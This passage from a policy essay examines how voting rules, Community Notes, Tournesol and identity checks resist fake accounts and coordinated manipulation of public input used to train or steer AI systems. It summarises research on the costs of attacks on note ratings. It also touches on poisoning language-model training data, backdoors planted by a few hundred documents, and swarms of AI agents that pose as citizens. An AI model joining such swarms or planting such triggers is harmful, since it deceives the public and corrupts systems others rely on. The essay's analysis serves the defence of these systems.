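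The loss of quality has two parts, roughly √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Recruiting more raters reduces the first part, because the median of a large group tends to be close to its average, but it increases the second. A developer who went from 100 raters to 200 would need four times as many comparisons from each rater to keep the second part from growing.

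The method also requires the model to be able to combine the features in any proportions. That may be possible for detail and warmth, but no answer can be both very thorough and very short. The features must be known in advance, and each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of them. These conditions might hold approximately for a small panel judging a few qualities, but they could hardly hold for everything a general-purpose chatbot does.

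### Guarantees for larger datasets

Many users supply whole datasets instead of comparisons from the developer's list. Farhadkhani and colleagues built Licchavi for such data, and it trains a shared model alongside a personal model for each user. They call a system α-strategyproof if a user's honesty leaves the shared model at most 1 + α times as far from that user's preferred model as their most effective lie would. If α is 0.1, lying can bring the shared model at most about 9 percent closer to the one the liar prefers.

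Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that Licchavi cannot always meet this standard. It does when a user's data determines each parameter independently of the others, which is not how neural networks learn. It comes close when there are very many users, for a value of α that depends on how their preferences are distributed. The researchers point out that Licchavi still resists manipulation better than some earlier methods for training shared and personal models, which a single user could manipulate almost at will with little data.

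Better guarantees are possible when somebody can check the answers later. Hao and Duan consider a navigation app that asks drivers whether a road is congested and later compares their replies with data from roadside sensors. The app gives more weight to drivers who turn out to be right. Hao and Duan proved that drivers then do best by being truthful, and that the app's average shortfall, compared with always trusting the most accurate driver, shrinks towards zero over time. If the app used the median reply instead, the shortfall wouldn't shrink towards zero, because a driver's past accuracy wouldn't affect the weight of their reply.

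This approach suits traffic better than politics, because no sensor can establish how freely a chatbot should discuss a disputed subject. The approach might help with factual questions, but only where the developer has a trustworthy source to check answers against, and a developer with such a source may not need to ask the public.

### When the trained model breaks the rule

Even a good voting rule guarantees little if the model only approximates it. Unanimity, one of the weakest requirements for any rule, means that answer A should score higher than answer B if everyone prefers A. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that reward models can violate this. A reward model scores every answer with the same parameters, so fitting most of the comparisons can make it rank a particular pair wrongly, even though the voting rule would rank that pair correctly.

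Someone who can supply answers, not just votes, has another way to manipulate the result. Suppose three raters prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Someone then adds a slightly clumsy rewording of B, which all five raters rank just below the original. Under a Borda count with two points for first place and one for second, B now beats A by 7 points to 6, even though all the raters are real and ranked the answers honestly.

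Adding near-copies of an answer can change the result of ordinary reward learning, because it ranks answers as the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues report that giving less weight to answers with many near-copies solves this problem if the developer has a good measure of how similar two answers are. Consultations can have the same problem, because participants often propose the statements that others vote on. A law on counting votes would therefore also have to cover how the organisers merge similar statements.

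### Why web text has no such guarantee

None of these results covers pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from trillions of words of text. The theorems assume a list of participants who each submit one set of preferences, and text collected from the web comes with no such list.

The limited amount of text per author is another obstacle. El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate the error this introduces into training. If each text pushes each parameter off by a random amount of typical size σ, an estimate of the author's true position from m texts is off by about σ√(d/m), where d is now the number of parameters. With 10,000 texts and one parameter, the error is 0.01σ. With 10,000 texts and a trillion parameters, it is 10,000σ. Honest authors will therefore seem to disagree enormously, even if they would agree given unlimited text, which makes manipulators even harder to detect.

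A smaller model would be easier to protect, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt it could be good enough. Adapting an argument by Alan Turing, they note that the human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses and that, if conversation needs only 1 percent of them, a model would need 10 trillion parameters. They admit this is an oversimplification, and the estimate looks too high because much smaller models now converse fluently. Their broader point still seems right, since even a model with a few billion parameters has far more parameters than most authors have written sentences.

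Filters and deduplication may still stop many attacks, but they cannot provide a proven limit on what an attacker could achieve. A performance standard for web text would therefore have to rely on tests, which can miss a hidden trigger.

### Unlimited fake accounts

Taking the median of people's votes gives them no reason to lie about their views, but they can still gain by voting twice. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) examines what voting rules can achieve when the organiser can't verify who is voting.

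Two modest demands on a voting rule are that nobody should gain by casting the same vote again under another name, and that nobody should be worse off for having voted. Together they mean that a second identical vote can neither help nor hurt the person who casts it, so it must leave the result unchanged. Under a rule that meets both demands, the number of people who support each option therefore cannot affect the result. If 999 people want option A and one person wants option B, the outcome must be the same as if one person wanted each, so the rule has to favour one option in advance or leave the choice to chance.

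A still stricter requirement is that people gain nothing from casting any set of extra votes, including votes for different options. A rule that meets it must be strategyproof, and its result can't depend on who cast which vote. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when there are three or more possible outcomes and people may hold any preferences, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships. The result of a dictatorship depends on which vote the dictator cast, so no rule meets the requirement under those conditions.

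The rules that remain possible under looser conditions are hardly democratic. In 2008, Conitzer identified the rules that qualify if they may use chance and must treat all options alike. Such a rule sometimes picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options and chooses the one everybody prefers, but it tosses a coin if anyone disagrees, so one fake account can turn a unanimous decision into a coin toss.

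When people choose a point on a line, a rule can start from a fixed default and move only if everyone wants to move in the same direction, stopping at the ideal point closest to the default. Under this rule, no one can gain by creating extra accounts, but one person who prefers the default can block a change that a million others want.

No developer would train a chatbot this way, so any practical rule will count accounts, and an attacker with enough accounts will win. A resilience bound can set the price of an attack. In the divided population with L at 0.001, moving the result from 0.2 to 0.8 took 802 fake accounts. These would cost about $80 at 10 cents each, or about $4,000 if identity checks raised the price to $5 each. The higher cost might deter a hotel but not a government.

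## How resistant systems have performed in use

Community Notes and Tournesol have used manipulation-resistant rules with the public for several years. Community Notes decides which user-written corrections appear under misleading posts on the social network X, and Tournesol recommends YouTube videos. Both learn from volunteers' ratings, though neither trains a chatbot. In simulations, small groups could manipulate the core of Community Notes for very little money. Its rule is also so strict that most corrections never appear. Tournesol has stronger mathematical guarantees, but far fewer people use it, and its designers tested its resistance only on simulated users.

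### How Community Notes counts ratings

Contributors to Community Notes write short notes that add context to a post, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). When Twitter (now X) launched the programme in 2021, a note appeared if at least 84 percent of its raters found it helpful. But raters tended to approve notes from their own political side, so a group made up mostly of one side could get its notes published.

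On February 28, 2022, the company switched to a bridging rule, which rewards notes approved by people who usually disagree. The rule predicts each rating with this formula:

expected rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's own leniency, and i_n is the note's score. The terms f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that usually corresponds to left and right. Nobody enters anyone's politics into the software. It finds the values that best predict all the ratings, with a penalty on large values, so two people who repeatedly rate the same notes in opposite ways end up at opposite ends of the scale. If a rater and a note are on the same side, f_u × f_n is positive and accounts for some of the approval. Only approval that politics doesn't explain raises i_n. X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40,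 f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

Suppose left-leaning raters are at −0.5 and right-leaning raters at 0.5, and that μ and every rater's leniency are both 0.17. A helpful rating is 0.66 above the rater's baseline (1 − 0.17 − 0.17), and an unhelpful one is 0.34 below it. One note gets 90 helpful ratings from the left and 10 unhelpful ones from the right. A straight line through these points falls from 0.66 on the left to −0.34 on the right. The note's score is the line's value at the middle of the scale, 0.16. A second note is rated by 50 people on each side, and 80 percent of each group rate it helpful. Both groups average 0.46, so the line is flat and the score is 0.46, or about 0.42 after the penalty.

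The old rule would have published the first note, which had 90 percent approval, but not the second, which had 80 percent. The bridging rule publishes only the second.

The switch seems to have made rating less partisan. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after it. A measure of how neatly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32 to 39 percent. Other changes at Twitter could have contributed. Ten independent evaluators also rated the later notes higher on average, but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference could have been chance.

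### Suppressing notes

A group that wants to protect a false post can rate accurate notes about it as unhelpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running X's published code on invented ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, so the researchers knew which notes were helpful. In the main test, when about 20 percent of raters voted down every helpful note from one political side, the code published none of those notes and treated the other side's notes as before. If honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5 percent of raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

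Community Notes ignores raters whose votes match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. This filter caught most saboteurs while they were rare. But when about 12 percent of raters voted down helpful notes from both sides, they changed the outcomes so much that their votes seemed to match, and the filter stopped working.

X had about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5 percent would be nearly 58,000 accounts, though fewer would be needed if they were very active. Taking down one particular note requires far fewer accounts. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, simulated attacks on 10,000 published notes using a reconstruction of the core rule. One established account could take down 24 percent of them, and five could take down 66 percent. Many published notes score only just above the threshold, with a median of 0.416 in a similar reconstruction. The reconstructions omit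 some of X's safeguards, and X sometimes lets a published note fall to 0.39 before removing it, so the real takedown rates are probably lower.

### Feigning agreement

Getting a bad note published is harder, because the attacker needs support from both sides. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) showed how a few accounts could fake that support, though only in simulation. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes.

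The attacker first gives each account a political identity. X publishes its ratings after 48 hours, along with its code, so the researchers could train a small model to predict a note's score and political position from its text. To make an account look right-wing, the attacker then has it rate ordinary notes as a right-wing person probably would. The researchers simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes, and the software placed them across most of the intended range, from −0.4 to 0.4. Accounts from both sides then all rate the target note as helpful, and the rule treats this as agreement between opponents.

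The team calculated how many such ratings would push recent notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7 percent of notes with scores below the median. That figure assumes accounts can take any position from −1 to 1; with the positions the simulated accounts reached, it was 7.0 percent. No note that raters had clearly rejected could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings, so the attack works best on notes that are already mediocre or better.

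Selvam and colleagues also found that rating a note as unhelpful can raise its score. If everyone who likes a note is on the moderate left, an unhelpful rating from the far left tilts the fitted line upwards towards the right, so the software predicts that people further right would like the note even more. X separately requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, so this trick alone could not get a note published. The requirement does little against the main attack, in which the accounts already pose as raters from both sides.

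### What an attack costs

To compare defences, Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost of manipulating one note:

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

The attacker pays to train the prediction model, for each account and for each vote. The total depends on how many votes are needed and how many accounts it takes to cast one vote that counts. Training costs almost nothing. Each account needs a phone number, at about $3 a month, and each vote takes about 10 seconds, worth 5 cents at California's minimum wage. Ten votes from ten accounts therefore cost $30.50 (10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05).

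That figure is somewhat too low for an attacker who starts with no accounts. It leaves out the ratings that establish each account's politics, which would add $50 for ten accounts at 100 ratings each. Accounts must also be six months old before they can rate, and paying for ten phone numbers for that long would cost $180. Even so, the total is only about $230, and the attacker can reuse the accounts.

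X already had some defences against repeated attacks by the same group. It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. Both are more likely to catch a group that attacks many notes than one that attacks a single note.

The team's new defence, which X has deployed, uses ratings that X requests from contributors. X recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone and withholds the note if the result differs too much from its ordinary score. An attacker can choose which notes to rate but not which accounts X asks. If X asked, for illustration, 1 percent of accounts about a note, the attacker would need about 100 accounts for each vote that counted, and the $30.50 attack would cost about $3,000. This estimate comes from the cost formula, not from an attack on the protected system. A government could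 easily afford that amount, but it would have to run a thousand accounts without their showing a pattern.

Changing the scoring formula could also help. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) add an estimate of each rater's quality to the formula. When they injected hostile ratings into real data, the targeted notes' scores still moved, but 8 to 39 percent less than under the existing formula.

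There is some evidence that people organise to influence notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reports efforts by Telegram users to push fact-checks. Some of these users may be sincerely recruiting others who agree with them, which is different from one person running ten accounts.

### The price of caution

By late January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes, and X was showing 7.9 percent of them. Raters had rejected another 4.0 percent, and the remaining 88.1 percent were marked "Needs More Ratings". Many of those notes are surely bad or unnecessary, but Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74 percent of misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it.

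Notes that do appear are often late. ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours, while Bertani and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours and note that a post gets half its reposts within about 6 hours. The delay matters because published notes seem to reduce sharing. Laprevotte cites studies in which they reduced reposts of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent.

Notes are also least likely to pass the rule where people disagree most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied 1.9 million notes and data on political opinion in 13 countries. As their title suggests, they attribute this to the design. If one party's supporters refuse to admit that their candidate lied, a note about the lie won't get support from both sides, however good its sources are and even if no one is manipulating the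 system.

Much of the delay comes from the penalty on high scores. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero. The note in the earlier example, which 80 percent of each side approved, would score 0.35 with 30 ratings and would need 60 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty makes it harder for a few fake accounts to publish a new note, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen. In the reconstruction, about 530,000 pending notes passed the other main checks, and a third of these had good enough ratings but too few of them.

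Laprevotte proposes publishing such notes by precedent. A new note would appear if its evidence were at least as strong as that behind five notes X had already published. The comparison uses four measures for each political side: the amount of support, the amount of opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters. The note would also need a minimum level of support, evidence no weaker than that of a note raters rejected, and the ability to withstand one additional strongly negative rating.

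This rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published, out of 857,256 written between November 2025 and August 2026. Where both rules would have published a note, the new one was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. The extra notes were of slightly lower quality. Raters whom X had asked at random gave them favourable ratings 86 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for all of X's published notes.

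The precedent rule also changes which attacks work. With it added to X's core rule, one established account could take down 5.6 percent of published notes in the simulation, compared with 24.4 percent without it. But five accounts could get 17.7 percent of pending notes published, up from 4.0 percent. A stricter version reduces that to 11.9 percent, but it adds only 19,927 notes and is only about ten minutes faster than X. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether it is worse to hide an accurate note or to show a misleading one.

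### How Tournesol limits fake accounts

Tournesol's volunteers choose two videos and say which one more people should see, and by how much. Hoang and colleagues designed Solidago, the software that has combined these comparisons since September 2023. It has six modules:

1. Trust propagation gives full trust, a value of 1, to people with e-mail addresses from selected institutions, who can then vouch for others. Someone who vouches for three friends gives each of them 0.8 × 1/(5 + 3) = 0.1. Someone who vouches for 1,000 fake accounts gives them less than 0.8 in total.
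2. The next module sets voting rights for each video. Untrusted accounts get a small vote, but their combined extra weight can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If ten fully trusted people have publicly rated a video, 100 unknown accounts share three votes, and so would 1,000. Private ratings count half because outsiders can't check them.
3. Preference learning turns each person's comparisons into personal scores for videos, with a margin of error for each score.
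4. Scaling adjusts for the fact that some people use stronger ratings than others. It takes the 100 most active users with sufficient trust as a reference.
5. Aggregation combines the personal scores with a version of the regularised median, which has a resilience bound. Instead of the middle score, it aims for one that about 80 percent of the voting weight exceeds. A video that half the users love and half hate therefore does badly, much like a partisan note on X.
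6. The last module converts the result to a displayed score between −100 and 100.

Hoang and colleagues proved limits for two of these modules. One person's vouches can change the total trust in the system by at most four times that person's own trust, even if the accounts they vouch for also vouch for one another. With Tournesol's settings, one full vote can move a video's score by at most 0.1 before the final conversion. If no trusted user has rated a video, unknown accounts can have a total of two votes, however many accounts there are. With everything else unchanged, those votes could raise the video's displayed score from 0 to at most about 20.

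These limits are much better than anything known for the core of Community Notes. But they assume the initial trust is sound, so they wouldn't stop someone who obtained hundreds of addresses at a trusted university, perhaps by hacking its mail server.

The other evidence comes from simulations in which untrustworthy users had preferences opposite to the honest majority view. With a tight resilience bound, the final scores still partly matched the honest preferences when most users were untrustworthy (the paper says "trustworthy" here, apparently by mistake). The simulations assumed that everyone with a trusted e-mail address was honest, so they couldn't test the system's most obvious weakness, which is dishonest users with trusted addresses.

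By September 2024, more than 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons covering 35,000 videos, or only about 11 per video, since each comparison covers two. X's contributors had cast about 133 million ratings by mid-2025. Hoang and colleagues didn't survey Tournesol's users, though several active ones told them that Solidago was a clear improvement. Deployment has shown that the software can run on a modest server with real volunteers, but not that it can withstand a determined attacker, since a site this small may not have attracted one.

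### Whether a statute would have kept up

A legislature that wrote Community Notes' rules into law at the program's launch would have required something close to majority rule, which Twitter abandoned about a year later. If it had waited until March 2022, it could have written, "A provider shall publish a note if, and only if, its bridging score is at least 0.40." That would have been an improvement, but it would now prohibit two of X's later changes. One is the check against requested ratings, which withholds some notes that score above 0.40. The other is a second scoring model, added in November 2025, which publishes some notes that have too few ratings for the core rule.

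A looser clause requiring "agreement among people who usually disagree" would have allowed both changes, but also the unprotected system, which ten accounts could manipulate.

Tournesol has changed just as quickly. The version that Hoang and colleagues launched in 2021 relied on Licchavi, trusted e-mail addresses and an early form of vouching that they already planned to replace. In 2022, Hoang and colleagues described a four-step design with a new method of spreading trust, and the six modules followed in 2023. A statute based on the first version would have preserved a system that its designers said excluded most potential contributors. A law that fixed either rule at launch would have been inadequate a few years later.

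A performance standard would have held up better over time. It might require that faking support for a note cost at least $1,000 and let the provider choose the method, such as random sampling or stricter account checks. By Selvam and colleagues' estimates, the core rule would fail this standard, but adding 1 percent sampling would make it pass. The regulator would have to update its estimates as accounts became cheaper or software took over the voting.

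But a site that never published a note would pass easily. The law would also have to set a minimum for useful output, such as the share of good notes that appear within a day, and someone would have to decide which notes are good. X's randomly requested ratings are one way to do this without having officials judge the notes. The law would need a separate limit on suppression too, since the precedent rule makes notes harder to take down but easier to publish by fraud.

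A duty to publish code and ratings might have done more good than either kind of mandate. Truong, Selvam, Laprevotte and their colleagues could test Community Notes because X publishes both. They could not study similar programmes at Meta and TikTok because neither company provides access to its data or algorithm. Attackers can also use published data to plan how their accounts should vote, but in this case openness led to a defence that X now uses.

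## Who may be counted: identity checks, anonymity and legitimate coordination

An election office can refuse a second ballot from the same person because it keeps a register of voters. Developers have no such register for the people who rate answers or write web pages. They can use substitutes, from phone numbers to government identity apps, and the better ones would make it hard for one person to pose as a thousand. But none stops a manipulator from paying a thousand real people, and strict checks exclude people who lack documents. A law also has to allow for unions, fans and protesters, who coordinate their input without pretending to be more numerous than they are.

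### Why somebody has to check identities

A computer on an open network can identify other participants only by the messages they send. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that such a network can't in practice stop one participant from posing as many unless a trusted authority verifies that each identity belongs to a different participant.

If no authority verifies identities, a site can test newcomers itself. Suppose it sets each new account a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop one minute. An attacker with 100 laptops can pass as 100 people, even if everybody has to solve the puzzle in the same minute. If people can join at any time, a single laptop can solve 1,440 puzzles a day and open an account with each.

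The site can instead let members vouch for newcomers. If three members must vouch for each newcomer, three dishonest members can admit as many fake ones as they like. Douceur concluded that these methods work only if everyone has nearly equal computing power, all the checks happen at once, and the site requires more members to vouch for each newcomer than there are dishonest members in the whole system. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

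The authority need not be a government. Tournesol trusts e-mail addresses from the World Health Organization because the organization controls who gets one. But Douceur warned that a system relying on somebody else's checks can lose its protection through an apparently unrelated change. If a trusted university began giving addresses to everyone who signed up for a free online course, those addresses would soon prove little about identity.

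### What AI-run accounts change

Many sites look for automated behaviour instead of checking identities, but this behaviour is getting harder to detect. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that solves a common type of CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to tell people from software, in no more attempts than a person needs.

Sites also look for accounts that are suspiciously alike, such as fifty that post the same text within an hour. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that AI could remove this clue. They describe a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these agents, each with its own slang and posting habits.

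This is still partly a forecast. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Africa, the components are emerging, but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. Older operations also had trouble persuading people. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of what Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But a fake rating doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the system counts it directly.

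AI also doesn't make every attack much cheaper. In the Community Notes example, ten established accounts cost $230, and most of that went on phone numbers, whose price AI doesn't lower. As labour gets cheaper, the price of an account matters more, and identity checks largely determine that price.

### Phone numbers, documents and vouching

*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a new kind of identity check and reviews existing ones. Phone numbers and e-mail addresses are so easy to get in bulk that they can't show that two accounts belong to different people. The paper cites a very rough estimate that the underground market for registering accounts is worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year.

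Some sites ask for a selfie with a driving licence. This raises attackers' costs, but AI tools can fake the picture, and criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports. Honest users have to hand over their name and face just to rate an answer. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people online have no identity document.

Vouching works better when it starts from people someone has already checked and when, as on Tournesol, the software caps how much trust each voucher can pass on. It still leaves out people who don't know any members. The record of vouches also shows who knows whom, which could be dangerous for dissidents.

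### The EU's identity wallet

EU law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds a state-issued identity record, by December 24, 2026. Use will be voluntary. Most states will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 countries had delivered a wallet. In December a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

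Some features of the EUDI wallet would suit public input. Each country must give every holder a unique record, and the wallet can prove that someone has a record without showing their name. It can also create a different pseudonym for each service. Services may not refuse these pseudonyms unless the law requires a real identity, as Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) explains in *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)*.

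But today's wallets can't enforce a limit of one account per person. Porcelli explains that the current design lets someone hold several pseudonyms at the same site, or delete one and get another. A site could verify that a real person was behind each account, but not whether ten accounts belonged to ten different people.

Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, describe a way to add the limit. The wallet would compute each pseudonym with this formula:

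nym = PRF_pns(scp ‖ idx)

Here pns is a secret number that belongs to one person, scp is the site's address, and idx is a counter. PRF is a scrambling function whose output nobody can predict without the secret number. If a site allows two accounts per person, the counter can only be 1 or 2. Anyone who tried to open a third account would have to reuse one of their two pseudonyms, and the site would detect the repeat.

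Another site has a different address, so the same person gets different pseudonyms there. The two sites couldn't tell that they shared a user, even with help from the state that issued the credential. The wallet also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a pseudonym comes from a genuine credential without revealing the credential. The limit fails if the state lets anyone register more than one secret number.

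The EU's technical framework treats such a limit as necessary in the long run, but Porcelli found no wallet release that includes it. A check based on the wallet would also exclude most of the world's chatbot users, who have no EU identity record. Digital rights groups warn that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, as Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports.

### Personhood credentials

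A personhood credential would prove that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer, without revealing who the person is. States could issue them, for example to everyone with a tax number, and so could private companies. World, Sam Altman's identity company, scans irises and by its own count has verified about 18 million people.

*Personhood credentials* recommends having several issuers. If a site accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, one person could open five accounts, but not a thousand. In return, no single issuer could shut anyone out. This matters most when the issuer is a government. Porcelli points out that a state can stop a person from getting new proofs by revoking their identity record, so a government could remove a critic from the count.

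*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) examines pseudonym parties, an alternative that needs no documents. People attend events held at the same time, and each person can get only one token because nobody can be in two places at once. This would exclude people who are ill, in prison or too far away.

Most of these checks are for accounts, but Porcelli would also let people vouch for websites. Each person could give badges to a limited number of sites without revealing their name. A developer collecting web text could give less weight to sites without a badge, so a propagandist with 200 disguised sites would need enough willing people to badge them all. A badge would not show that a site's content was honest or even that a human wrote it. The idea is only a proposal, and a developer who applied it today would have to give less weight to nearly the whole web.

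### Credentials for sale or hire

The best evidence of how such checks fail comes from Idena, a blockchain project that promised one vote per person when it launched in August 2019. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve picture puzzles within the same two minutes, so one person could rarely maintain more than two or three accounts. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that the puzzles kept bots out but that a few operators gained control of many real people's accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40 percent of accounts. Some groups were cooperative, but in most, the operator at best paid people to solve the puzzles and hand over their keys. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

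Idena had tried to prevent the sale of accounts by locking a fifth of each member's earnings inside the account. A buyer had to worry that the seller would withdraw the money, which would cancel the account. This discouraged sales but not rentals. Verified members earned only about $2 to $14 a round. If people rented out their accounts for that much, a thousand accounts would cost at most $14,000 a round, which many companies could afford.

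Biometric checks have a similar weakness. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described reports that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register with Worldcoin, now called World. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that the guarantees hold only as far as people can't resell or share a credential and AI agents can't generate one. Limiting the number of accounts per credential still helps, because someone renting out a credential can offer only the few accounts it allows. Requiring regular renewal also helps, because a buyer has to keep going back to the original owner.

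People can also let software use their credentials. Snow reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that World has launched a toolkit for this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests tying every agent to its owner's single credential, so that others can see when ten agents belong to one person. The ten agents could then share one vote. But if a million people let the same company's assistant rate answers for them, that company could sway a million valid votes without creating any fake accounts.

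| Check | What it stops | Whom it leaves out | What it reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail or phone number | Casual duplicates | People without a phone | A contact detail that can link accounts across sites | Attackers buy numbers in bulk |
| Identity document | Repeat accounts under one name | People without papers | Name and face | AI forgeries and bought photos |
| Vouching | Outsiders without accomplices | People who know no members | Who knows whom | Dishonest members admit fakes |
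| EU wallet, current design | Accounts with no real person behind them | People without an EU identity record | As little as a pseudonym | One person can hold several pseudonyms |
| Personhood credential | One person holding many accounts | People whom no issuer can enrol | That the holder is a real person | Owners rent or lend it |

### Groups that coordinate openly

Even a perfect register wouldn't stop real people from acting together. *Personhood credentials* describes an online poll to name a new Mountain Dew flavour, in which pranksters pushed "Hitler did nothing wrong" to the top. If enough of them were real people, a limit of one vote each would have changed little. The organisers made an editorial decision to take the poll down.

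Other groups have better reasons to coordinate. A union might ask its members to downvote answers that misdescribe a strike, or fans might try to get a little-known singer recommended. Computer scientists call it algorithmic collective action when people change their own data together to influence what a system learns. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studied this mathematically and in experiments on tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés, and found that a very small share of users can be enough to influence the system.

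The reason is that a group can choose a signal hardly anyone else uses. If one résumé in 100,000 already contains an unusual symbol, and a group making up one user in 1,000 agrees to add it, about 99 percent of the résumés with the symbol will come from the group. The model's training on such résumés will then come almost entirely from the group. The same happens when 250 planted documents create a backdoor. The influence is narrow in both cases, and the freelancers couldn't use this trick to change how the software treats everyone else's résumés.

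In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether fans could promote a song by coordinating changes to their playlists, using a model that a music streaming company had published. Simulated fans inserted the song at chosen points in their own playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data could get the song recommended up to 40 times as often as songs that appeared equally often in the data. A developer who blocked every small group from having an effect like this would stop real fans as well as a record company using fake accounts.

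Some groups want to make a system worse. Artists use tools such as Nightshade to alter their images so that any model trained on the images is damaged. The Conversation's *In the face of rampant AI, is ‘data poisoning’ a new form* (2026) argues that data poisoning can be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies seriously harm people's rights with the state's approval. It cites the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help stabilise a constitutional system even though it is illegal. The article concedes that poisoning may hurt people who trust a chatbot too much.

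Rawls supports only part of this case. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he defined civil disobedience as a public act that appeals to the majority's sense of justice. An artist who announces that her images are poisoned comes close to meeting this definition, but someone who secretly plants false medical advice does not, whatever their motive. It also isn't clear that the artist breaks any law. According to the article, British or American computer misuse laws may apply to individuals who poison data, but altering one's own picture seems very different from hacking.

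### Three possible legal tests

A legislature could define inauthentic input by false identity, false numbers or a concealed sponsor. The tests give different answers in several ordinary cases.

| Case | False identity | False numbers | Concealed sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A union openly asks its members to vote | No | No | No |
| An artist poisons her own images under her own name | No | No | No |
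| A dissident posts under one invented name | Yes | No | No |
| A company runs 1,000 fake accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company secretly pays 1,000 people to praise it | No | No | Yes |
| An operator secretly controls 1,000 real people's accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reporter publishes an invented ranking under his own name | No | No | No |

False identity is a poor general test for manipulation because it would also catch dissidents who use false names. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-name policies deter bots but also endanger activists and whistleblowers. The test makes more sense where a system gives some people's input extra weight. If a developer counts doctors' ratings of medical answers more heavily, one person who falsely claims to be a doctor distorts the result.

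False numbers, where one actor poses as many, are the closest equivalent of ballot stuffing. A rule against them would cover a swarm of AI agents posing as separate citizens, but not an immigrant who uses AI to write one comment in a second language. It would also allow a publisher to own 200 local news sites if the sites disclose their common owner.

That test misses a company that secretly pays real people. A rule on concealed sponsors would cover it, but sponsorship is a matter of degree. A fan who receives a free concert ticket has a sponsor of sorts, and a campaign group may have good reasons to protect its donors' names. The rule would need to set a minimum payment or require proof that the sponsor told people what to say.

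The ban sketched at the start covered accounts or websites that conceal "who controls them or how many people they represent". The first part, about control, would apply to the dissident. A narrower ban could cover only accounts or websites that conceal how many people they represent, and leave paid input to a separate rule. It would not apply to the artist or the reporter, which seems right. The reporter lied about hot dogs, but he didn't pretend that anyone else agreed with him. A legislature that wants to punish false statements or sabotage would need a different law.

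### What happens to sincere minorities

A rule that resists fake accounts, such as taking the median, can also ignore real people with unusual needs. Suppose 100 people say, on a scale from 0 to 10, how fully a chatbot should describe images. Eight are blind and answer 9, while the other 92 answer 2. The average is 2.56, but the median is 2, the same as if the blind users had never answered. Ignoring the eight would be right if they were fake accounts, but the median can't distinguish the two cases because the numbers are the same.

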